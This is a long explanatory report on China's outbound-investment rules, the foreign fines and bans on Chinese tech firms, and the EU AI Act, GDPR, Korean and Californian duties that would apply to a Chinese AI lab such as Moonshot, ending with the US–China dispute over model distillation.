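Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry's research institute, explained the reasoning to CCTV News in July. He said officials used to manage companies mainly before they invested, and some companies then neglected their later obligations. Foreign contacts would ask him how China managed its investors. China has more than 50,000 companies in over 190 countries and regions, and Zhou argued that the government needs to know how they are doing in order to negotiate with host countries on their behalf.

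Han Kun sets out the main duties. Article 13 bars investors from exporting banned technology, services or data, or restricted ones without a licence. It also bars some indirect ways of doing this, such as sending engineers abroad or training foreign staff in order to pass on the technology. Article 15 creates a security review for investments that may affect national security, and for later sales of the assets. Article 16 concerns corporate governance and internal controls, and Article 17 bans unfair competition.

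| Conduct | Fine for the company | Fine for responsible individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Investing in a prohibited project | 0.5% to 1% of the investment, if the company refuses to correct it | 50,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Investing without the required approval or filing | 0.1% to 0.5%; 0.5% to 1% if it refuses to correct it | 20,000 to 50,000 yuan |
| Obtaining approval by deception or bribery | 0.1% to 0.5%; 0.5% to 1% if it has already invested | 20,000 to 50,000 yuan |
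| Refusing to cooperate with a security review or obey its result | Loss of illegal gains and a fine whose size awaits further rules | None listed |
| Unfair competition with harmful results | None listed; an order to correct it | None listed |

A company that put 100 million yuan (about $14 million) into a foreign subsidiary without filing would face a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan, and up to 1 million if it refused to correct the violation. These fines are modest for a large technology company, but the other sanctions are more serious. Officials can ban an investor from investing abroad for one to three years in any of these cases. If the investment is unlawful or the investor defies a security review, they can also order it to stop the investment and sell its shares or assets by a deadline. The Financial Express' *China expands curbs on foreign deals tech transfer after Meta Manus block*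 stresses this power to unwind completed deals, which Beijing formalised after ordering Meta to undo its purchase of the AI start-up Manus.

The list does not include breaking a host country's law. A Chinese company that violates Italian privacy law can expect action from the Italian regulator, but it doesn't appear to face a fine under Order 837. The 2014 duty still applies because the new regulation does not replace the Commerce Ministry's measures. Officials might also read the article on governance and internal controls as covering compliance with local law. Even so, the State Council has set fines for breaching several duties that protect Chinese interests, but apparently not for breaching the duty to obey foreign law.

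Order 837 sometimes makes it harder to satisfy a foreign authority. Ning, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *从资本出境到能力出境*, an analysis from the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, that documents filed with a foreign regulator may count as an export of data under Chinese law. A company has to check them against Chinese rules first, and the foreign regulator's rules do not exempt it from that check.

China could still penalise some breaches of host-country standards by changing its investment categories. Article 11 lets ministries decide which investments to encourage, restrict or prohibit, and Zhou expects them to update the catalogues. Investments that fail local safety or environmental standards were placed in the restricted category in 2017. If ministries moved them to the prohibited category, a company that refused to correct such an investment could face a penalty of up to 1% of the investment's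 value. There is no sign that they plan to do this, and the change would do little about a chatbot that mishandles personal data.

Many AI services may fall outside Order 837. A lab can offer API access from servers in China, or publish an open-weight model, without buying or controlling a business abroad. Such a lab may have made no outbound investment, even if it has millions of foreign users. Chinese export and data laws still apply to it, as do the laws of the countries where its users live. The 2018 guidelines probably cover it too, but they are only advisory.

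## What fines and blocks have Chinese tech companies faced abroad?

European regulators have fined Chinese technology companies hundreds of millions of euros since 2023 for mishandling data, tracking shoppers and failing to deal with unsafe goods. India has banned TikTok and more than 200 other Chinese apps, and the United States forced TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to give up control of its American business. Better compliance could have prevented many of the fines, but it may not lift the bans, which are about Chinese ownership.

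### Does Beijing mention the penalties?

According to CCTV News, the stated reason for the overseas measures is that Chinese cyberspace enterprises have not expanded abroad widely or deeply enough. In questions and answers published by Xinhua, the Party commission's office praises what companies have achieved so far, saying China has a group of large companies with international influence. It also lists international operations among the abilities it wants to strengthen. Neither account mentions a foreign fine, ban or investigation.

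Neither China Daily nor MLex's summary connects the plan with penalties abroad. The closest they come is the condition about guarding against risks. China Daily also reports that officials want more exchanges abroad in digital infrastructure, AI, e-commerce and mobile payments.

The connection is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, because officials would have little reason to offer compliance guidance if companies had no trouble with foreign rules. But the wish for growth would explain most of the overseas measures by itself. CPA Australia's *新格局、新趋势、新挑战 2025-2026 年中企出海调研报告*, a survey report on Chinese companies abroad, puts China's outward direct investment at $174.4 billion in 2025, up 7.1%, and links the push abroad to saturated markets at home. Of the nine motives that the surveyed companies rated, new markets came first and "responding to national policy" came fourth.

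### The main cases

| Company | Authority and law | Complaint | Measure | Latest known position | Can better conduct cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temu | European Commission, Digital Services Act (DSA) | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal and dangerous goods | €200 million fine, May 2026 | Temu has to correct the breach | Yes |
| AliExpress | European Commission, DSA | Weak controls on illegal goods | Binding commitments, June 2025 | Provisional finding of a further breach, June 2025 | Yes |
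| TikTok | European Commission, DSA | Addictive rewards; incomplete advertising database | Binding commitments, August 2024 and December 2025 | Provisional finding on addictive design, February 2026 | Yes |
| Shein | CNIL (French data regulator), cookie rules | Advertising cookies without valid consent | €150 million fine, September 2025 | Shein corrected the site and announced an appeal | Yes |
| TikTok | Irish Data Protection Commission, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Transfers of Europeans' data to China; poor disclosure | €530 million fine and an order on transfers, May 2025 | TikTok appealed; a court paused the order in late 2025 | Partly |
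| DeepSeek | Garante (Italian data regulator), GDPR | Inadequate answers about its use of personal data | Order to stop processing Italians' data, January 2025 | Separate consumer case closed after DeepSeek made commitments, January 2026 | Partly |
| TikTok and other apps | Indian IT ministry, Information Technology Act | Threat to sovereignty and security | Ban on 59 apps, June 2020, and about 200 more that year | Government denied unblocking TikTok, August 2025 | Rarely |
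| TikTok | US Congress, a 2024 law on apps under "foreign adversary" control | Chinese control of the app and its data | Sale or ban | New joint venture took over in January 2026 | No |

### Breaches a company can cure

Four of the cases concern conduct that a company can change while remaining Chinese. In the largest, the European Commission fined Temu for inadequately assessing the risk that its service could spread illegal goods, not simply because dangerous toys were on sale. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce this risk. Officials found that Temu's 2024 assessment fell far below the required standard, and that its recommendations and promotions encouraged people to buy the illegal products, which included faulty electronics and dangerous baby toys.

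The law firm King & Wood Mallesons describes the case in *上半年数字经济领域合规与市场准入“卡脖子”事件盘点* (2026) and advises exporters to produce risk assessments that an outsider can check. These assessments should cover product types, suppliers, past complaints, removed listings and delivery, and companies should change how they handle goods based on the results. The firm also recommends independent testing and a team that can answer regulators quickly. An official Chinese guide could easily include all of this advice.

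The fine was also fairly low. The DSA allows up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about €3.2 billion on the €53 billion that King & Wood Mallesons reports for Temu in 2025. Temu's fine was roughly a sixteenth of that. The law firm itself puts the maximum at €2.8 billion, which implies a lower turnover.

Companies that cooperate early can avoid a fine. In 2024 ByteDance introduced TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave people points for watching videos and let them exchange the points for vouchers. The European Commission opened a case over the risk of addiction, and TikTok permanently withdrew the rewards from the EU within months. In June 2025 AliExpress made binding promises on detecting illegal goods and tracing sellers. Its case continued because officials provisionally found on the same day that it had too few resources for moderation and did not properly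 penalise repeat offenders.

Shein was founded in China and is now headquartered in Singapore. The CNIL found that its French site placed advertising cookies on visitors' devices before they had made a choice, and placed more after some visitors clicked "refuse all". Shein fixed the site during the proceedings, so the regulator didn't need to order changes. Two months earlier, the French consumer authority had fined Shein €40 million over misleading discounts, after inspectors found that more than half of the advertised discounts they checked offered no price reduction. Shein accepted the penalty.

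DeepSeek's experience in South Korea may be the most encouraging for a Chinese lab. The country's privacy regulator found that the chatbot had sent users' data, including what they had typed into it, to companies in China and the United States without consent. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and suspended new downloads in February 2025. It revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean app stores in late April.

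### When the problem is partly Chinese law

The Irish decision against TikTok is harder to classify. About €45 million of the fine was for failing to tell users properly where their data went, a problem that a better privacy notice can fix. The other €485 million was for the data transfers themselves.

TikTok kept most European data outside China, but its staff in China could view some of it remotely. The GDPR treats this access as a transfer and requires the company to ensure that the data keeps protection essentially equivalent to Europe's. The Irish regulator found that TikTok had not shown it met this requirement, because it had not properly assessed Chinese laws on counter-terrorism, espionage, cybersecurity and intelligence that differ from European standards.

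TikTok responded that the Chinese authorities had never asked it for European users' data, as *后TikTok时代*, a datayuan blog post on data rules for exporters, also notes. That does not settle the matter, because a transfer must also be safe against future requests. TikTok also damaged its own case by disclosing in April 2025 that a limited amount of European data had been stored on servers in China, after telling the regulator throughout the inquiry that it stored none there. The regulator opened a second inquiry into this in July.

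TikTok could end the breach by cutting off access to the data from China, but it would then have to run its European service without its Chinese engineers. More careful handling by those engineers would not fix the breach, because they would still be subject to Chinese law. Beijing could issue guidance explaining the European test, but its officials would be in an awkward position if they advised companies on how to protect data from the Chinese state.

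Before its order against DeepSeek, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what data the company collected, for what purpose, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. However, the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and a competent adviser would have quickly corrected this error. The storage of data in China is harder to resolve, and remains a problem even if DeepSeek gives better answers.

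Berlin's data protection commissioner raised the same objection in June 2025, when she reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it transferred user data to China. Neither measure covered DeepSeek's open-weight models, which European companies can still download and run on their own servers without sending user data to China.

### Security exclusions

India imposed its first large ban on Chinese apps two weeks after a border clash with China killed 20 Indian soldiers. On 29 June 2020, the government banned 59 apps, including TikTok, WeChat and Shein, citing India's sovereignty, defence and public order. TikTok had about 200 million users in India at the time. A later ban included AliExpress. The government invited the companies to answer its concerns about data, then made the first bans permanent in January 2021.

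Shein has since returned to India, but it gave up control of its business there, which confirms how little its conduct had mattered to the block. It licensed its brand to Reliance, one of India's largest companies, which launched a new Shein app in February 2025 selling clothes made in India. Reliance runs the platform and keeps the data in India, and the Indian government told parliament that Shein would have no access to that data.

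TikTok tried harder to satisfy the United States. It moved American users' data to servers run by the US company Oracle, and by its own account spent more than $2 billion on this and other safeguards. It also negotiated a draft security agreement with the US government, but officials eventually judged it insufficient. In April 2024, Congress then passed a law that named ByteDance and TikTok and would ban the app unless ByteDance sold it.

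The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, accepting the government's concern that China could obtain data on 170 million Americans. The government had acknowledged in the lower court that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. It relied on what Beijing could require of ByteDance, a risk that would remain even if the company had done nothing wrong.

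Donald Trump postponed the ban several times and in September 2025 approved a deal that valued the American business at $14 billion, according to datayuan. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each took 15% of the joint venture, which began operating the following January. ByteDance kept just under 20%, the most the law allows. The valuation is many times the combined European fines, but ByteDance did not lose all of that, because it sold the stake and kept some of the business.

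Several governments have also banned DeepSeek from official use. Citing security concerns, Australia banned it from federal government devices in February 2025, and Taiwan banned it in public agencies. These bans are much narrower than India's because ordinary people can still use the chatbot, but they keep DeepSeek from gaining government customers.

### Do regulators treat Chinese companies unfairly?

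Chinese officials and companies often describe these measures as discriminatory. After India's first ban, the Chinese embassy in Delhi accused the government of singling out Chinese apps and abusing the security exceptions in trade rules. In a defence made six years before the Action Plan, the Foreign Ministry added that China always asks its companies to follow local law abroad. Shein called the French cookie fine disproportionate and suggested it was politically motivated, and TikTok complained that Ireland had singled it out for using contracts that thousands of other companies also use.

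King & Wood Mallesons use similar language in their title, calling the cases "chokehold" (卡脖子) incidents, a term familiar in China from American restrictions on chips. Their advice is much less dramatic and is mostly about keeping better records.

Regulators say they apply the same law to everyone. Asked about possible Chinese retaliation over Temu, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU was only enforcing existing rules. Comparing the European fines with penalties on American companies is a fair test of whether regulators treat companies equally.

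| Issue | Chinese company | American company |
|---|---|---|
| Sending Europeans' data abroad (Ireland) | TikTok, €530 million (2025) | Meta, €1.2 billion (2023) |
| Breaches of the DSA (EU) | Temu, €200 million (2026) | X, €120 million (2025) |
| Cookies without valid consent (France) | Shein, €150 million (2025) | Google, €325 million (2025), partly for advertisements in Gmail |
| Making cookies harder to refuse than accept (France) | TikTok, €5 million (2022) | Facebook, €60 million (2021) |
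| Chatbot privacy (Italy) | DeepSeek, order to stop processing data (2025) | OpenAI, order to stop processing data (2023) |

The comparison largely supports the regulators. Meta was fined €1.2 billion over data transfers abroad, compared with €530 million for TikTok. datayuan's post gives a different impression because it leaves out Meta's fine and compares TikTok's with two smaller ones that did not concern transfers abroad, €225 million for WhatsApp and €390 million for Facebook. The post also lists the complaints that the Austrian privacy group noyb filed over data transfers by WeChat, AliExpress, Shein, Temu and Xiaomi, but noyb's founder, Max Schrems, became known for cases against Facebook that overturned two agreements on sending data to the United States.

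X's fine was smaller than Temu's but a heavier burden, because X is a far smaller business. The European Commission closed a case against TikTok without a fine on 5 December 2025, the same day it fined X. Both cases involved the duty to keep a searchable public database of advertisements. TikTok had promised to improve its database, while X was still contesting its case.

ByteDance is subject to the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. King & Wood Mallesons report that the European Commission found two breaches of the law in 2025. The Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping users from finding better offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for using personal data without giving users a proper choice.

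Shein has a better argument about the size of its fine, which was well above Facebook's and the €35 million that the CNIL fined Amazon for cookie breaches in 2020. Regulators can also apply a general law fairly and still choose their targets for political reasons. King & Wood Mallesons note that the Temu decision came as the EU was hardening its policy towards China, and that it partly answered American complaints that the DSA targets American companies. Officials in Brussels therefore had a political reason to welcome a large case against a Chinese company, even if the evidence justified it.

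The most important difference between Chinese and American companies in Europe is how they can resolve orders to stop data transfers. Meta, like TikTok, faced such an order, but in July 2023 the EU approved a new arrangement with Washington that let American companies receive European data again. The EU has no such arrangement with China, and one seems unlikely while European regulators distrust Chinese surveillance law, so TikTok has to resolve the problem itself.

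The complaint that Chinese companies are treated differently is correct for the American law and the Indian bans. The US law applies only to companies controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. India used a general power to block websites, but applied it to lists of apps with Chinese connections and did not treat American apps the same way. The dispute is over whether the security risk justifies this treatment. China is poorly placed to object in principle because it blocks Google, Facebook, YouTube and X, but that doesn't make every foreign ban proportionate.

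### How much could compliance guidance help?

The three fines in the table of cases add up to €880 million. Better advice could have prevented €395 million of that, or 45%, made up of the Shein and Temu fines and the disclosure part of the TikTok decision. The other 55% is for TikTok's data transfers, where better advice would help only if TikTok were willing to cut off access from China. The total leaves out other fines, including the €345 million that the Irish regulator imposed on TikTok in September 2023 over its handling of children's data. TikTok could have avoided that breach too, and including it would raise the preventable share to about 60%. The total also leaves out losses from the Indian and American exclusions, which probably cost the companies more than all the fines together.

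Both percentages overstate what guidance would achieve, because companies rarely broke the rules out of ignorance. Temu can easily afford legal advice, and the duty to assess risks is one of the best-known parts of the DSA. The CNIL's cookie fines against Google were widely reported five years before it fined Shein. Large companies may find it cheaper to grow first and fix their sites later, and a guide from Beijing would not change that calculation.

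The plan's priorities also limit its reach. The fines have mostly hit shopping and video apps, while the Commission names computing power, cloud services and AI as the strong industries it wants to send abroad. DeepSeek is the main AI case so far and the best argument for guidance. The company misjudged whether European law applied and admitted neglecting Korean law, and a short briefing could have prevented both mistakes.

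A survey suggests that many less famous companies could use similar help. CPA Australia, a professional body for accountants, worked with Deloitte China and the Shanghai National Accounting Institute to survey executives and finance heads at Chinese companies, and received 175 valid responses. Respondents rated six kinds of difficulty abroad from 1 (no challenge) to 5 (extreme challenge), with 3 meaning an average challenge. "Compliance and risk" scored highest at 3.53, which suggests companies found it moderately hard, but "organisation and talent" scored 3.52, so the difference is too small to mean anything.

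The sample came from companies employing CPA Australia's members and the Institute's alumni, across many industries, so it does not represent the technology sector. Only a third of respondents listed Europe as a main region for their foreign business, compared with 67% for Southeast Asia. "Compliance" in the report also covers far more than internet law, with examples including carbon and labour checks on European supply chains, customs records in Mexico and wages in Vietnam. The sponsors have an interest in the result because Deloitte sells advice to companies going abroad and the other two train accountants.

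The answers about preparation are more useful than the ranking, although they concern financial risk. Some 47% of companies had only basic plans for common risks, and 21% had no system and reacted once something had gone wrong. Only 9% monitored risks throughout their foreign operations, compared with 26% of companies with revenue of at least 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion). Among companies still at the stage of exporting from China, 39% reacted only after a problem occurred. Those exporters have more to gain from free official guidance than Temu or TikTok.

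## What would obeying foreign law require of a Chinese AI lab?

In the European Union, a Chinese lab with a chatbot, paid API access and published weights has to document its models, respect European copyright, disclose what it trained on and protect its users' data. If its models are among the most advanced, it also has to test them for serious risks. South Korea and California require less. A lab that met all these duties could still get into trouble with the US government over distillation, the practice of training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one.

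Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, for example, distributes its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in all three ways. On 23 October 2026 it added the model to its chatbot and its API, which lets other companies' software use the model over the internet. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised to release the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

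### When the EU's AI Act applies

The Act applies to any company, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) on the EU market. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording. The European Commission's rough test is whether a model generates language, images or video and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 3 trillion parameters, is far above that threshold.

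"Placing on the market" means first supplying the model in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. The chatbot, the API and the downloadable weights each count. The Act still applies to Moonshot when it gives the weights away, because it sells access to the same model. Moonshot remains the "provider", the company legally responsible for the model, even when Hugging Face hosts the files.

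A lab can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU. Tencent has done this with several Hunyuan models, whose licences do not cover the EU, Britain or South Korea. A European company that builds such a model into a product anyway becomes the provider itself. Moonshot would also have to close its chatbot and API to Europeans, which would defeat the purpose of going abroad.

### The duties on every model

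*Article 53* of the Act lists four main duties, and Article 54 adds a fifth for companies outside the EU.

| Duty | What Moonshot would have to do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Record how it designed, trained and tested the model, with the computing power and energy used | The AI Office, on request |
| Documentation for customers | Explain what the model can and cannot do and how to integrate it | Companies that build on the model |
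| Copyright policy | Identify and respect rights holders' refusals to let others mine their content | No duty to publish it |
| Training-data summary | Describe the training content on an official template | Everyone |
| Authorised representative | Appoint someone in the EU, in writing, before launch | The AI Office |

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models. Companies that build on a model can help enforce the rules by reporting its provider through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), available since July. For example, a Berlin software firm that never received proper documentation for Kimi could report Moonshot.

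The copyright duty may be the hardest to meet after the fact. European law lets companies mine online text and data unless the owner has reserved the right, for example through a website's instructions to automated crawlers. The recitals to the AI Act, which explain its purpose, extend the duty to models trained outside Europe. Moonshot would therefore have needed to check for these reservations when it collected data in China. If it didn't, a policy written in 2026 could help only with its next model.

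The public summary is shorter than a full list of sources, but its template covers public datasets, licensed data, user data and content from websites. A large company has to name the top 10% of the web domains it took content from. The template also has a part on synthetic data, meaning training material that other AI models produced.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rule that the lab must enable its representative, a person or firm, to carry out the tasks in the mandate. A representative who has reason to think the lab is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why, so reputable firms will probably want to see a lab's documents before they accept the job.

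### Do open weights reduce the duties?

Publishing the weights can exempt a lab from both kinds of documentation and from appointing a representative, which are three of the five duties. To qualify, the lab must also publish information on the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The lab may still sell optional services, so Moonshot's paid API would not disqualify it. The copyright policy and the training-data summary remain compulsory because the weights reveal little about the training data.

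Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2". The European Commission accepts terms that require attribution but rejects licences that demand separate permission once a product passes a certain size. K2's condition seems closer to an attribution requirement.

From 23 October until the weights came out 12 days later, people could use K3.1 Pro only through Moonshot's own services. The exemption requires public weights, so Moonshot probably couldn't rely on it during that period and needed a representative before the launch. Other labs that sell access to a model before publishing its weights have the same problem.

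A much larger obstacle is that the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of serious harm across the EU from the most capable models.

### Is Kimi K3.1 Pro a systemic-risk model?

The European Commission's *Article 51* describes two ways a model can get this status. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can change the threshold, which was still 10²⁵ in late November 2026.

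A standard formula gives a rough estimate of training compute: six operations for each parameter in use, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters but used only 32 billion of them for any one token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

K2 was therefore at less than a third of the threshold. K3.1 Pro is three times as large. If it used the same share of its parameters and the same amount of training data as K2, it would reach about 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold, and 12% more data would take it over. Later training also counts, and Moonshot AI says it used substantially more computing power at that stage than for Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based. K3.1 Pro is probably over the threshold, though its share of parameters in use and amount of data may differ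 from K2's.

A lab that passes the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, or earlier if it already knows from its plans that it will pass. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. Moonshot could point to stronger models, but it would have trouble making that case because it claimed in its launch post that K3.1 Pro matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models. The post reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, also ranked K3.1 Pro above GPT-6 Astra.

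The added duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, are to:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

Moonshot would also lose the open-source exemption, so all five basic duties would return.

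These rules are awkward for a lab that publishes weights. A company with a closed model can add a filter when it discovers a danger, but Moonshot can't change copies that people have already downloaded, so it has to do most of its safety work before release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which is far above its predecessor's 33%. The AI Office could reasonably accept the filtering as a precaution and still ask why Moonshot considered the remaining ability safe to publish.

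### Which rules apply in December 2026?

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment, in force since 27 July, did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines and other enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 |
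| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Ban on certain AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses | December 2027 or later |

Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. K3.1 Pro is too recent to qualify, so all the model duties applied to it from its first day.

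The AI Office can now demand documents, examine models, order a lab to reduce risks and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The office can also order a lab to withdraw a model from the market. Withdrawing Kimi would stop new downloads from official pages and close the European API, but it would not affect existing copies.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with a turnover of €800 million last year, including its sales in China, could therefore be fined up to €24 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the maximum stays at €15 million, which could be severe for a young company. A lab with a turnover of €60 million could in theory be fined a quarter of that. The actual fine must be proportionate and reflect how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

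During an investigation, a lab can also be fined under the same article for giving the AI Office misleading information or refusing it access to the model, even if the model is sound.

### What the chatbot adds

Moonshot also has duties for its chatbot, which the open-source exemption for models doesn't remove. It has to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and mark the text, images or sound that the service generates. The disclosure duty still applies from August despite the July amendment, according to Cooley, another law firm. Older systems have a later deadline for marking content, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

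If the chatbot can make images, the European Union's new ban on sexual deepfakes also matters. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers tools designed to make them, as well as general tools that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Filters on prompts and outputs can be enough for a hosted service. Users can run published weights without those filters, so their safeguards have to be in the model itself, though the regulation takes account of how a company distributes its system.

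Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own model. A lab like Moonshot would therefore deal with the AI Office about the labels on its chatbot instead of 27 national regulators.

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so national authorities still enforce the EU's rules on personal data. A company with a main office in the EU deals mostly with the regulator in the country where that office is. A lab with no EU office can face each national regulator separately, as DeepSeek did when authorities in several countries questioned it.

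People tell chatbots about their health, their work and other people, so the lab holds sensitive data even if it never asks for any. Its main duties are to:

- have a legal ground for each use of the data, including the use of conversations to train new models;
- tell users plainly what it collects, why, for how long, who receives it and where it goes;
- answer requests to see, correct or delete data, and objections to its use;
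- assess the risks before any processing that is likely to be dangerous for users;
- keep the data secure and report most breaches to the regulator within 72 hours;
- appoint a GDPR representative in the EU, a separate role from the one under the AI Act.

Sending data to China requires further safeguards. The EU's board of data regulators has accepted that a person in Paris who types into a service run directly from Beijing makes no legal "transfer", because no European company passes the data on. This would still be a weak defence for Moonshot, since the board also holds that a company must consider the risks of foreign government access in such cases, and Berlin's regulator treated DeepSeek's flow of data to China as an unlawful transfer.

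Training on personal data makes compliance harder, especially if a lab releases the model's weights. The same board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because it may sometimes be possible to extract that data. If someone asks a lab to erase false claims about them, the lab can filter its own chatbot's answers but not those of thousands of downloaded copies, and it is unclear what a regulator would accept instead.

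The highest GDPR fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The imaginary lab above could face up to €32 million on top of its AI Act fine.

### South Korea and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026 and covers foreign services that affect Korean users or the Korean market. A chatbot provider must tell users that its service uses generative AI and label the output. Larger foreign companies, such as those with at least a million daily users in Korea, must appoint a local representative. Risk assessment and other safety duties apply to systems that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, ten times the EU threshold.

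California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It also applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons.

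| | EU | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for safety duties | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Highest fine under the AI law | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 30 million won (about $20,000) | $1 million per violation |
| Likely position of K3.1 Pro | Full duties, including systemic risk | Disclosure and labels | Below the threshold |

The last row relies on the rough estimate above, but the Korean and Californian answers would change only if K3.1 Pro used about ten times as much compute as estimated. The Korean government also promised companies at least a year without fines. A Chinese lab with a limited budget for lawyers should therefore start with Europe. In Korea, the privacy regulator is a more immediate concern than the AI law, because the regulator has already acted against DeepSeek.

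### Have Chinese labs complied?

No Chinese lab had signed the EU's code of practice by September 2026, judging by the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Labs can use the code's voluntary measures to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The list had 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and France's Mistral, and Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were not listed. The Commission warns that new names may take time to appear.

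Refusing to sign the code breaks no law, and Meta hasn't signed either. A lab that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies, and it can expect more questions from the AI Office. Signing can also help reduce a fine. Chinese labs have accepted voluntary safety commitments elsewhere. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed a set at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 alongside American and European companies. Chinese labs may therefore have stayed off the European list more because of cost, caution or a low opinion of the benefits than because of hostility to safety rules.

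It is harder to tell whether the labs have produced the required documents, because most go only to regulators and customers. The training-data summary has to be public, but it is unclear whether any large Chinese lab has published one in the EU format. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish technical reports that are often more open about engineering than those of their American competitors. These reports contain much less about data than about engineering. The Kimi K2 report describes the model's training material as web text, code, mathematics and knowledge, but does not name the websites.

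Because K2 came out in July 2025, Moonshot has until August 2027 to document it, but K3.1 Pro has no such allowance. The AI Office does not seem to have fined any Chinese lab, but it had held its powers for only four months by early December.

European and American companies have an interest in whether Chinese labs comply. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. If they sell these products in Europe, they depend partly on the original lab's documentation. A company that adapts a model normally becomes its provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which few can afford. Customers who need the documentation could therefore push Chinese labs to comply sooner than regulators do.

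### Why compliance won't end the distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web reported that the six included Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. None of the AI laws described above forbids distillation.

Distillation is common in many countries and is not illegal in itself, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. But it can breach a contract. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms similarly restrict this without its permission. A company that finds a breach can close the account or sue, though a judgment would be hard to enforce against a lab with few assets outside China.

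At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some of this activity could go beyond breach of contract and amount to intellectual-property theft. Theft would be difficult to prove from the answers alone. American copyright law protects human authors, so it may not protect a chatbot's text, and an answer that any customer can buy is hardly a trade secret. The case would be stronger if a lab had used false accounts or evaded technical blocks to collect the answers.

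At the same talks, two months before the public accusation, Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique for developing AI. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, but a US official familiar with the exchange told Reuters that they made no concrete commitments. The CAC did not respond when Reuters asked for comment in November.

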